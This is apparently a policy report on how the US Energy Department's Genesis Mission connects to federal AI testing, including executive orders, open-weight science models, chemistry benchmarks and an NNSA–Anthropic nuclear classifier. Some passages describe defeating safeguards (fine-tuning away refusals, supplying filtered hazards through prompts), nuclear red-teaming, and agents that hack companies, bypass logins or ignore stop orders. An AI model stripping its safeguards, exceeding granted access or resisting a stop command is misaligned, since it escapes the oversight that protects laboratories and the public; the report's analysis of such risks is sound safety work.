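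A likely explanation came in June, when Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, citing unnamed sources, reported that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on the same subject. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally, so the agreements seem to have remained in place after the announcement was removed.

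The dispute was partly about who should control testing. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and OpenAI was among the companies that argued for preserving CAISI's power. David Sacks and other White House advisers worried that an overzealous testing process would slow deployment, whoever ran it. In April, the White House had also asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he took charge.

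Federal testing is useful to Genesis mainly if laboratory scientists can see the results. A civilian agency can publish an assessment, which a materials team could read before building an agent on the model. If security agencies keep the assessments secret, a team without clearances has to repeat the tests or work without the results. In late August, the Wilson Center still described CAISI as publishing evaluations, so any halt was probably partial or temporary. But the evaluations the Center listed were all of Chinese models, which a national laboratory is unlikely to choose for sensitive work.

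### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defending government networks and critical infrastructure. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray considers section 3, on frontier models, the most consequential part for developers. That section gave three bodies 60 days to set up a testing scheme: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security.

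For a company with a new model in development, the scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The company asks the government whether the model is likely to be a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model with advanced cyber abilities.
2. Agencies assess the model against classified benchmarks. One such test might ask it to find a way into a copy of a hospital's network.
3. The NSA director decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, Michael Kratsios, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.
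4. If it is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The company and the government choose those partners together, so that a power company, for example, can repair its weak points before attackers get a similar tool.

The order is less clear about the third step than this list is. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director just after a clause about setting the threshold, which could mean that the director only decides how capable a model must be to be covered. Defense One (2026) read the phrase more broadly, as a power to decide which systems meet the threshold. That reading makes more sense in practice, since somebody has to apply the threshold to actual models.

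The 30 days end when the company releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. If a company planned to give a model to a group of hospitals on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might get it in December. Testers could therefore have more than a month before general release. But 30 days is a maximum, and a company that offered only three days of access would still be within the framework.

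A company can also offer no models for testing. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service said the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued for judging AI's high-stakes outputs on verifiable evidence rather than "institutional faith".

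#### Whether the Energy Department has a task

The Congressional Research Service's list of tasks under the order does not include the Energy Department, and the order itself never names the Department or its Secretary. Its closest reference is an instruction that the lead agencies work "in coordination with other agencies, as appropriate". The lead agencies could use this to bring in NNSA or a national laboratory, and they might well want the laboratories' supercomputers and security experts, but the order does not require them to involve either.

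Kratsios connects the two programmes. The order requires the lead agencies to consult him on the benchmarks and the framework, and he provides general leadership of the Genesis Mission. He could suggest that the Department run the same tests on its own models and agents, although the order doesn't direct him to.

Even if he did, the tests would miss much of what might go wrong in Genesis. The threshold for a covered model depends only on cyber abilities, so a chemistry model that could design a new toxin but couldn't write an exploit would fall below it. Biden's 2023 order required the Department to build tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, among others, and Executive Order 14409 does not restore any of that requirement.

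There was a reasonable case for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks first. By June, companies had models that could do so, and Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials. CAISI could still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements. The narrow scope is a problem mainly if people take a pass on the cyber benchmarks to mean that a model is safe in general.

#### The framework of August

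The lead agencies had until 1 August to finalise tests of how well frontier models can attack computer systems. Companies choose whether to take part. A White House official said the agencies met the deadline and were discussing next steps, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Stanciuc noted that rogue agents had broken into real companies only weeks earlier. The August framework addresses this problem only in part. In the terms used for Genesis, it tests for a dangerous capability and not for unwanted behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a model will hack when nobody has asked it to. Two agents might score equally well on breaking into a test network, but when told to analyse a dataset, one might ask for a missing password while the other bypasses the login. To tell them apart, a tester would have to give them ordinary work with a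 tempting shortcut and watch what they do.

This matters for laboratory agents, which will work with passwords, instruments and expensive computing time. Most of them will probably be too weak at hacking to count as covered models, but an agent doesn't need exceptional skill to misuse access a laboratory has given it.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The Energy Department does have a part in NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June, three days after the order. The Energy Secretary is to help companies protect their advanced AI and data centres. According to the Congressional Research Service, he shares this job with the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center, in consultation with Kratsios. They might run joint tests, share information with companies or provide technical support.

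The laboratories are well suited to this because their staff have long experience of protecting weapons secrets on large computers, and a company that wants to stop a foreign government from copying its model's weights faces a similar problem. A laboratory team might, for instance, try to extract the weights from a sealed server and then help the company close any gap it found. This is AI security in the strict sense, and the team could do it well without querying the model.

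NSPM-11 also requires AI systems adopted by national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Suppose an NNSA engineer has an agent running a long series of simulations and tells it halfway through to favour accuracy over speed. A steerable agent makes that change. If she then tells it to stop, a controllable agent stops and cancels the jobs it has already sent to the supercomputer. An agent that finished the queue because the results were nearly ready would not meet the requirement.

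The requirement would presumably apply to a Genesis agent that NNSA adopted for weapons work, but probably not to the university chemist's enzyme agent or to most of what the Department's civilian laboratories build. Most of the checks on AI in the list of 26 challenges also belonged to NNSA.

It is also unclear what would count as meeting the requirement. The Congressional Research Service's summary mentions no test or pass mark for steerability, though the standard evaluation methods the memorandum requests from the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence might supply one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) instead emphasises that commanders, directors and agency heads remain accountable for meeting the memorandum's obligations. This gives investigators someone to question after a failure but does not require anyone to report it.

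In his June order, Trump tells agencies to consult NIST, CAISI's parent, but gives the Energy Department no role. His June memorandum includes the Energy Secretary, but its section on AI threats mentions only security officials and not CAISI, according to the Hindustan Times. Trump does not tell the Department and CAISI to work together in either document.

### The agreement between NIST and the Energy Department

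NIST announced on 4 August 2026 that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department's Office of Science, which funds most of the Department's civilian research. The announcement mentions neither CAISI nor the evaluation of models, although CAISI is part of NIST and the memorandum looked like the best opportunity to connect Genesis with federal model testing.

The two agencies agreed to coordinate and share resources on Genesis challenges, including in biotechnology, quantum science, and the design and discovery of materials. NIST will contribute two projects through centres it runs with MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. The first would use AI agents and robots to make American factories more productive, starting with the manufacture of drones for civilian and military use, with the aim of increasing production capacity tenfold in two years. The second would use agents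 to detect cyberattacks on power grids, water plants, hospitals and other infrastructure, and repair the damage, very quickly.

Safety comes up in the factory project, where NIST describes the robotics as "human in the loop". The cyber project uses AI to protect people from attackers, which is valuable, but it doesn't test the danger from AI itself. An agent that can find and fix a weakness in a power grid faster than a person can react also has much of the knowledge needed to exploit it. Of all the work linked to Genesis, the cyber project might come closest to producing a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409, but the announcement doesn't mention the order's benchmarks.

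NIST's announcement summarizes the memorandum and focuses on drones and power grids, so it may have left out a clause on evaluation. The agencies are still discussing further areas of collaboration and could add model testing later. Biotechnology would be a sensible place to start, because CAISI already works on biosecurity and the Department wants AI agents that design organisms.

However, NNSA, which has the nuclear weapons expertise, is not a party to the agreement, so any joint work on nuclear risk would need another agreement or channel.

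Executive Gov reported that the Energy and Commerce Departments signed a memorandum in 2024 on joint research and development for safe and secure AI. The subjects announced in 2026 were instead science, manufacturing and cyber defence. NIST's announcement doesn't mention the 2024 memorandum, so it leaves open whether the two departments still work under it.

### TRAINS and the Department's own testbed

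TRAINS was still operating in May 2026. In its announcement of the company agreements, NIST said that evaluators from across the government may take part in tests and regularly provide feedback through the taskforce. The taskforce therefore seems to contribute to testing in practice. It is also the clearest example in 2026 of an arrangement that includes both the Energy Department and CAISI.

The laboratories' current contribution is harder to establish. Ten joined at the start, but NIST's figure for May 2026 is a count of agencies, not laboratories. All ten might still be active, or a few NNSA specialists might do most of the work. NIST's account of feedback concerns companies' models. Nothing in it suggests that members test the models the Department builds for Genesis, though the members' methods would probably suit some of those models.

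In April 2026 the Department introduced its own testing platform, the Mjölnir AI Testbed. The Department's office for energy-sector cybersecurity built it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. A utility or laboratory uploads a model, and the platform attacks it to measure how easily it can be manipulated or made to leak data. Because every model faces comparable attacks, a grid operator choosing between two forecasting models can see which is more robust and by how much.

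Edwards (2026) wrote in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* that the Mjölnir testbed advances the Genesis Mission and measures how likely a model is to behave "incorrectly or unsafely". This is closer to a safety test than anything in the Genesis order, but it still focuses on what happens during an attack or failure. If an attacker feeds a grid model false temperatures and the model recommends shutting down a healthy line, Mjölnir should reveal the weakness. It is less likely to catch an agent that pursues the wrong goal when nobody is attacking it, and it isn't designed to test whether a model knows how to make a weapon.

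Mjölnir shows that the Department can build a shared testing service without a new order. Its use is optional for national laboratories and utilities. Requiring every Genesis model for the power grid to be tested on it before deployment would be a small step, but neither FedScoop nor Edwards mentions such a rule.

### CAISI's new name and its chemistry test

By 28 October 2026, CAISI had changed its name for the second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the order is number 14434 and tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents wherever the law permits.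 Agencies reacted quickly. NIST last edited its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) on 30 September, the day after the signing.

The new name is a poor guide to the centre's work, because agencies were changing the term everywhere and the order left the federal definition of "Super Intelligence" to a proposal due within 60 days. The chemistry benchmark that the data company Scale AI published with the centre that same October day is a better guide.

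FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark, DualChem, as 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and is partly meant to estimate how much a model would help a novice.

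Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly on average. The best scored about 67 percent. More worryingly, the models' assessments of how serious a dual-use question was often differed from those of experts, and models usually answered even when they identified the risk. The researchers expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such relationship.

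These are Scale's own figures, and a novice would need more than correct answers to chemistry questions to make a working weapon. The test is still unusually relevant to Genesis. If a laboratory trained a frontier model on the Department's chemical data and its score rose from 50 to 80 percent, the model would be better at chemistry, as the chemists wanted, but it might also be more useful to someone making a poison. Only the second half of the test, on when the model declines to answer, would show whether its safeguards had kept pace.

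Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. The Department would presumably have to ask Scale or CAISI to run the test or arrange secure access. Scale says the government chose chemistry as the first subject and that it could build similar tests for other fields. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST would also use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. Genesis therefore has federal tests of both accuracy and danger that it could use, but no instruction to use them.

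### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day he signed the order on terminology, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and creates no new law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control:

- Technical controls, with monitoring of a model during training and deployment.
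- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The wording of the first layer is surprising because the administration had avoided the vocabulary of AI safety for a year. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies agreed to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and to ensure that the models don't hack or enter systems "in unintended ways". Unlike the August framework, this covers how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Trump signed this commitment on alignment ten months after signing the Genesis order, which contained none.

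The accord is a commitment by companies, however, and gives neither Genesis nor the Energy Department a task. It doesn't appoint a government auditor or specify a testing method, either of which might have brought in the laboratories or CAISI. The Department also trains models and builds agents, so one could reasonably expect it to meet the same four conditions. A laboratory could monitor its agents, have a separate team check the monitoring, invite outside evaluators and report to the Department. The accord was written for companies with boards of directors, and nobody seems to have proposed that the government sign it as a developer.

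Genesis might benefit indirectly from the accord between Trump and six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the commitments. Every company that signed except Meta is also among the 24 organisations that signed Genesis agreements with the Department in December 2025. If these companies' controls improve, the Department will start from safer models. However, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are Genesis partners that didn't sign the accord, and no company's audit would cover what a laboratory does to a model afterwards.

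On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its job is to reach out to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members. None of these people is from the Energy Department. The campaign's government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, features Genesis prominently as the country's "flagship SI-for-Science initiative", but describes it as a way to solve scientific problems and gives it no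 safety role.

The Force may still affect the laboratories through its work on incidents. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other system failures", and recommend better responses, including ones that use the government's existing powers. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role is due within 120 days, around 1 February 2027. If Clayton reads "system failures" broadly, his recommendations could cover a laboratory agent that exceeds its instructions with no hacker involved, which would fill one of the largest gaps in the Genesis documents. Under a narrower reading, laboratories would report only intrusions, as they probably have to already.

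Better reporting would also help establish whether any of the agent incidents of 2026 reached a national laboratory. Stanciuc describes the victims of the summer's break-ins as companies, but this is weak evidence that no laboratory was affected. An incident on a classified network would probably remain secret, and a laboratory whose own agent misbehaved might record it as a failed experiment.

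## Open-weight science models and safeguards against misuse

Most of the Genesis Mission's safeguards against misuse depend on the Energy Department controlling access to its own computers. For example, the order requires the Department to vet the Platform's users. The Department loses that control once it publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download them and run the model elsewhere. In the summer of 2026, the Department announced that it would publish the weights of a new group of science models, starting with Genesis-Science-1.

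### Genesis-Science-1

Arcee AI, a small American company that builds open-weight models, leads the development. According to its *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), published on 22 July, the language model will be in the trillion-parameter class and built on the next generation of the company's Trinity models. Trinity Large had 400 billion parameters (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026).

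Genesis-Science-1 will mainly be used for scientific computing. For example, if a physicist inherited an old Fortran program, an unfinished simulation and inconsistent logs, the model would repair the code, decide which runs to repeat, and leave a record that another scientist could check. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) lists code modernization, experimental analysis, simulation campaigns, materials science and energy systems as the first training areas. Biology is not among them, which lowers the immediate risk. But the laboratories may also contribute "materials and chemistry collections", and the Department wants its open models to serve biology too.

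Arcee curates the training data, then trains, evaluates and releases the model. Laboratory scientists supply material, design evaluations and judge the results. The company running the tests has also promised a release date, although the laboratories can decide what many of those tests measure.

Arcee promised to release the weights "later this year". In late October 2026, the Department of Energy still listed the open models as announced, and its list of Genesis resources included no released model. There seem to have been no public reports of a release by 4 December, so the Department probably still had time to add tests.

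Genesis-Science-1 is unlikely to be the only open-weight model in the programme. Axios reported in May 2026 that a second American open-weight company would provide models to the national laboratories (*Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*).

### What the Department asks of contributors

On 7 August the Department of Energy (2026) asked companies, universities and other institutions to contribute models, scientific data or help with fine-tuning. The department sets out the terms on an application website hosted by Argonne National Laboratory (Department of Energy, 2026). The table compares these terms with the published plans for the model.

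| Subject | What the Department asks for or promises | What the instructions and plans leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Data documentation | "Transparent provenance" for models; a description of contributed material and its proposed terms of use | A check for hazardous content |
| Evaluation | Benchmarks, held-out tests and scoring rubrics from contributors; expert review of scientific results | A test for dangerous capabilities |
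| Safety | Human approval of decisions involving safety, security, publication and resource use | Protection once someone runs the model outside the governed system |
| Release | Weights, a technical report, and public workbench and demonstration materials | A safety result that the model must achieve first |

A reviewer could use provenance records to find out where a set of chemical reactions came from and who owns it, but someone would still have to check whether any of the reactions are steps towards a nerve agent.

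The Department of Energy puts each application through five reviews, which it calls gates. The first four cover whether the material suits the science, who holds the rights to it and how it must be handled, whether experts and tests are ready, and whether it will work with the rest of the system. The fifth is the final selection. A careful reviewer could stop a hazardous dataset under "rights and handling", but the name suggests that this gate is about ownership and confidentiality. Arcee AI says that the laboratories' materials enter the programme only after the Department's own release review, which presumably catches classified and export-controlled information. Like Gil's rule that access to a model should follow from its training data, that review checks each item but not what a model learns from all of them together.

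The first deadlines were also short. Applicants had until 14 August to offer data for the foundation stage, and those selected had to deliver it by 28 August. Two weeks is very little time to search a large technical collection for hazards, though the Department expects to open a new window every three months.

The instructions do allow safety researchers to contribute. The Department accepts held-out tests and asks for scientists who can review the model's behaviour, so a biosecurity group could offer a misuse test, though the Department would still have to select it.

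The Department of Energy doesn't claim that open weights are safe by themselves. Its *About Genesis-Science-1* tells institutions that they will still need permissions, evaluations, sandboxing (running the model in a closed-off environment) and audit logs, and must enforce these controls themselves. This is good advice for a national laboratory, but someone who downloads the model to make a weapon will leave the controls out.

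### Why published weights are harder to protect

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. It can also screen conversations with a separate program, such as the nuclear classifier NNSA developed with Anthropic. If testers discover a dangerous weakness, the company can switch the model off the same day. Arcee could publish a corrected version of Genesis-Science-1, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

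A user with a model's weights can also train away its refusals. Developers usually add these late in training, after the model has learned the underlying chemistry or biology. A little further training on examples in which the model answers weakens the refusals but leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing safeguards of this kind had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights.

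A licence can prevent misuse only by people who obey it. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that Arcee released its earlier Trinity-Large-Thinking under Apache 2.0. That licence lets anyone modify and redistribute the model. Size is a better obstacle, since a trillion-parameter model needs expensive hardware. The expense would keep out many amateurs, but a well-funded group could rent the machines.

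This matters largely because harmful and beneficial knowledge are often hard to separate in chemistry and biology. A model's prediction of how a molecule will act on a human protein can help a chemist find a medicine or help someone choose a poison.

### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Filtering removes dangerous material from the data before training, so the model never learns it. This suits open-weight models better than refusal training, because an attacker can't extract knowledge the model lacks and has to supply it.

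*Deep Ignorance* is the best-known test of filtering training data for language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues checked training documents against a list of terms, passed the suspicious ones to a classifier, and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of text), more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

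Filtering worked less well when the attacker supplied the missing information in the prompt or through a search tool, because the filtered models could still use it. This is a serious limit for Genesis-Science-1, which will work as an agent with tools and documents. The model will also be well over 100 times larger than the ones in the study, and a larger model might infer some of the removed information from the related science that the filter left in.

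Evidence from a specialised biological model is less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, an open genome model, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning the model on sequences from harmful human viruses restored some of the missing ability. The fine-tuned model scored 0.6 on one prediction task relevant to misuse, where guessing would score 0.5, so it was still far from a reliable design tool.

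These results are compatible. Filtering makes misuse harder, but it protects less when the removed data are public and the attacker knows how to train a model.

For Genesis-Science-1, the filter would have to cover Arcee's own training data as well as the laboratories' contributions, since filtering Argonne's chemistry collection wouldn't remove hazardous material that Arcee had gathered elsewhere. It would also have to cover synthetic text, which other AI models generate. The Decoder reports that Trinity's training data included over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. If the model that generated the text had learned hazardous information, its output could reintroduce what the filter removed from human-written sources.

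The decision also has to come early. Arcee trained Trinity's base model for 33 days on 2,048 processors, at a cost of about $20 million. If testers find dangerous knowledge in a finished model, the developer can try to suppress it cheaply, though the suppression may not last, or pay for another training run.

Filtering also makes a model less useful for some scientific research. Toxicologists need to know what makes a compound poisonous, and vaccine designers need to know about viruses. A laboratory could keep an unfiltered version of the model for them on its own machines. The Department already separates open models from classified ones, so this arrangement would be familiar.

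### Testing before release

The Department of Energy has staff who could test the model. Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads the "AI Security & Safety" group at ModCon, the programme's model-building consortium, according to the Department's *ModCon* (2026). He also represented the laboratory on the TRAINS taskforce when it began, so he is an obvious link between Genesis and the federal testers. Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads the consortium's separate evaluation group. In April the Department promised safety benchmarks for each model in the programme, which ought to include this one. The published plans for Genesis-Science-1 don't mention either group or the benchmarks.

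DualChem, the 600-question chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISI, could serve as a test. A Scale researcher told FedScoop that one question might be about how to synthesise a protein, using a process that can produce either a good material or a bad one.

The Department could run the test three times: on Arcee's base model, on the finished Genesis-Science-1, and on a copy fine-tuned by testers to remove its refusals. The difference between the first two scores would show how much the scientific training added. The third score would show what a determined user could get from the model after release. The Department could compare this score with those of open models already available to download. If the fine-tuned copy scored no higher, publishing Genesis-Science-1 would add little risk in chemistry.

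The part of DualChem on when a model declines to answer is much less useful for an open-weight model, because users can train that behavior away. Good judgment about when to decline would still help against careless or casual misuse, but the accuracy score matters more.

The benchmark has other limits:

- It covers chemistry, so a good result would reveal little about biological or nuclear risks.
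- Genesis-Science-1 will carry out long tasks with tools, and an agent may achieve more over a week of work than it does question by question.
- Scale has published averages, but the public account gives no score above which a model is too dangerous to release. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, said the government has to make that decision.

A matching biology test might take a while to develop. Scale and the federal centre published DualChem 20 months after announcing their partnership in February 2025. A second benchmark would probably take less time, but Arcee planned to go from announcement to release in about five months.

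### Staged and vetted access

A developer can also release a model gradually. Arcee and the Department already plan a first stage in which selected contributors will get early access to evaluate the model. They want help improving it, but this early access could also give outside testers a month to look for dangerous abilities while the weights are still private.

In a second stage, the Department could host the model on its science cloud and let a wider group use it. Chemists would get most of the scientific benefit, and the Department could see what people tried to do with it. It would publish the weights only after it had the results of that stage. Some researchers would lose out, particularly those who want to study the model's internals or keep their data on their own machines.

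The Department could give only vetted users access to the riskiest models. A biologist, for example, would apply with her name, institution and a project description, then use the model on the Department's computers. Giving approved users the weights would be much less safe, because one leaked copy would have the same effect as a public release.

The Department could combine these approaches. It wants teams to adapt Genesis-Science-1 to particular fields, and it could publish a version for old simulation code while limiting a biology version to vetted users. This works best if the biology version depends on unpublished laboratory data, because if the data are public, others can download the general model and do much of the same fine-tuning.

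### Biology rules under Executive Order 14292

Federal biosafety policy doesn't fill the gap. In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". Sokhansanj and Arnold list three main tasks that it gave to the White House science office:

- Revise or replace the 2024 framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA.
- Replace the 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, which the government had withdrawn.
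- Write a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" gain-of-function and other dual-use biology done without federal money. Gain-of-function research alters an organism in ways that can make it more dangerous.

By December 2025 the National Institutes of Health and the Agriculture Department had banned funding for gain-of-function research, but officials hadn't finished several of the other updates. In late August 2026, the Wilson Center found that there was still no new government-wide screening rule.

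None of these tasks, as Sokhansanj and Arnold describe them, involves training or publishing an AI model. The rules would apply to a model's users when they order DNA or start work on a pathogen. Like the screening proposal in the AI Action Plan, this could stop someone from making something designed with an open-weight model. But screening depends on the supplier checking the order, and it doesn't help with most chemical weapons.

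The third task, a strategy for privately funded research, matters most for open weights. Someone who downloads Genesis-Science-1 may have no federal grant and so fall outside rules that come with federal funding, but the strategy could cover that person's experiments. The White House could also extend the new dual-use policy to models trained on pathogen data, though none of the three tasks requires this.

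Biden's 2024 memorandum was more direct and included a safety rule for biology and chemistry models that agencies published. Trump rescinded the memorandum less than seven weeks before Arcee and the Department announced Genesis-Science-1. The rule might not have covered a model trained mainly on code and simulations, but it would probably have covered a later version for biology.

### The case for open scientific models

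Scientists have unusually good reasons to want open models. A laboratory that publishes a result may need to rerun the same version of a model five years later, but a company can retire a hosted model at any time. Laboratories may also have data that they can't send to an outside server. Work that depends on a closed model is also harder to check. The Axios article on Reflection AI quotes a stronger claim, "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model," but that is an exaggeration, since scientists use closed models every day.

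Openness also lets more people benefit from a model. Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026) describes UMA, a family of models that simulate atoms. In a study with two universities, UMA models identified many crystal forms of drug molecules without extra training, which helps researchers understand how a pill dissolves. High school chemistry teachers can now use a tool built on the same technology. Meta is promoting its own work, but these are real uses, and some of the users could never have built such a model. However, the examples support open simulators better than they support Genesis-Science-1, because a language model can explain a procedure to someone who wouldn't know what to simulate.

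Another argument for the Department to release Genesis-Science-1 openly is that people who want an open model could otherwise download a Chinese one, and American testers would have had no say in its training. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that Chinese open models still outperform American ones, and that Nvidia signed an open letter in July asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Arcee AI argues that a national laboratory should care who trained its models and under which country's laws.

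This argument is strong when the new model is about as capable as the ones already available. It weakens as the Department adds what nobody else has, such as unpublished experimental data and its scientists' working knowledge, and adding these is the reason for building the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, broadly supported open models but warned that people might misuse them for cyber or biological attacks. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the question, as Nvidia and Arcee do on the other side.

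The strongest reason for caution is that the Department can't take back a dangerous model once it has published it, whereas delaying a harmless one by two months sets scientists back two months. For a model that repairs Fortran and manages simulations, a short round of tests followed by open release seems reasonable. A version trained on laboratory biology would need its training data filtered, tests on a copy that doesn't refuse requests, and probably access limited to vetted users. The Department could start by adding a sixth gate, for hazardous content, before one of its quarterly application windows.

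## AI safety research the national laboratories already do

Energy Department staff have already run some of the tests that an open science model would need before release. Since 2024, NNSA has tested a company's models with questions about nuclear weapons, Los Alamos has watched beginners attempt genetic engineering with a chatbot's help, and Oak Ridge has measured how readily science models, including its own, answer dangerous requests. Most of the laboratories' other public work concerns accuracy and resistance to attack, and very little concerns alignment.

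### From red-teaming to a nuclear classifier

In April 2024, NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether it would give people dangerous nuclear information. The work took place in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of testing, the two sides began to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows:

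1. NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with the company.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that checks conversations as they happen.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of test prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
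4. NNSA checked the results, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts solved a problem for both sides, because NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (21 August 2025) reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

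These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous. Anthropic says only that the test set had "hundreds" of prompts, but if there were 300, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier with an actual false-alarm rate of 3 percent would have about a 9 percent chance of flagging none of them. Even a low false-alarm rate matters because nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 100 false alarms for every dangerous conversation.

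When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, it did produce false alarms, flagging some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A further step that reviews several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic's account gives no detection rate for real traffic.

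Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called the company's promise "security theater". She argued that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection is a good reason not to read the 94.8 percent as a measure of how much danger the classifier prevents. But a model could help a weapons programme by explaining and combining public physics, and the classifier checks for signs of that purpose whether or not the answer is secret. Outsiders can't easily settle the argument, because the best evidence is what NNSA's testers got out of the model, which is presumably classified. The objection would be weaker for a model trained on the Energy Department's restricted data.

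Anthropic wrote in its 2025 announcement that NNSA was still evaluating its models and that Anthropic would share the method with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It is unclear whether the evaluations continued in 2026, especially after NNSA's public duty to test frontier models ended that June.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

In 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI set out to measure how much AI systems help people with hands-on laboratory work. Most studies have measured this help, which researchers call "uplift", with written tasks, but a chatbot may be able to explain a procedure that a beginner still can't carry out. The OpenAI announcement described tests of GPT-4o's vision and voice features, and Los Alamos expected to study how well experts carried out and corrected a safe protocol.

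The resulting study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was smaller and tested a different group, ten laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use the internet but no AI. Each person had three days to insert a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, grow them, and make them produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. A mass spectrometer then showed whether the bacteria had produced it.

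| Result | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
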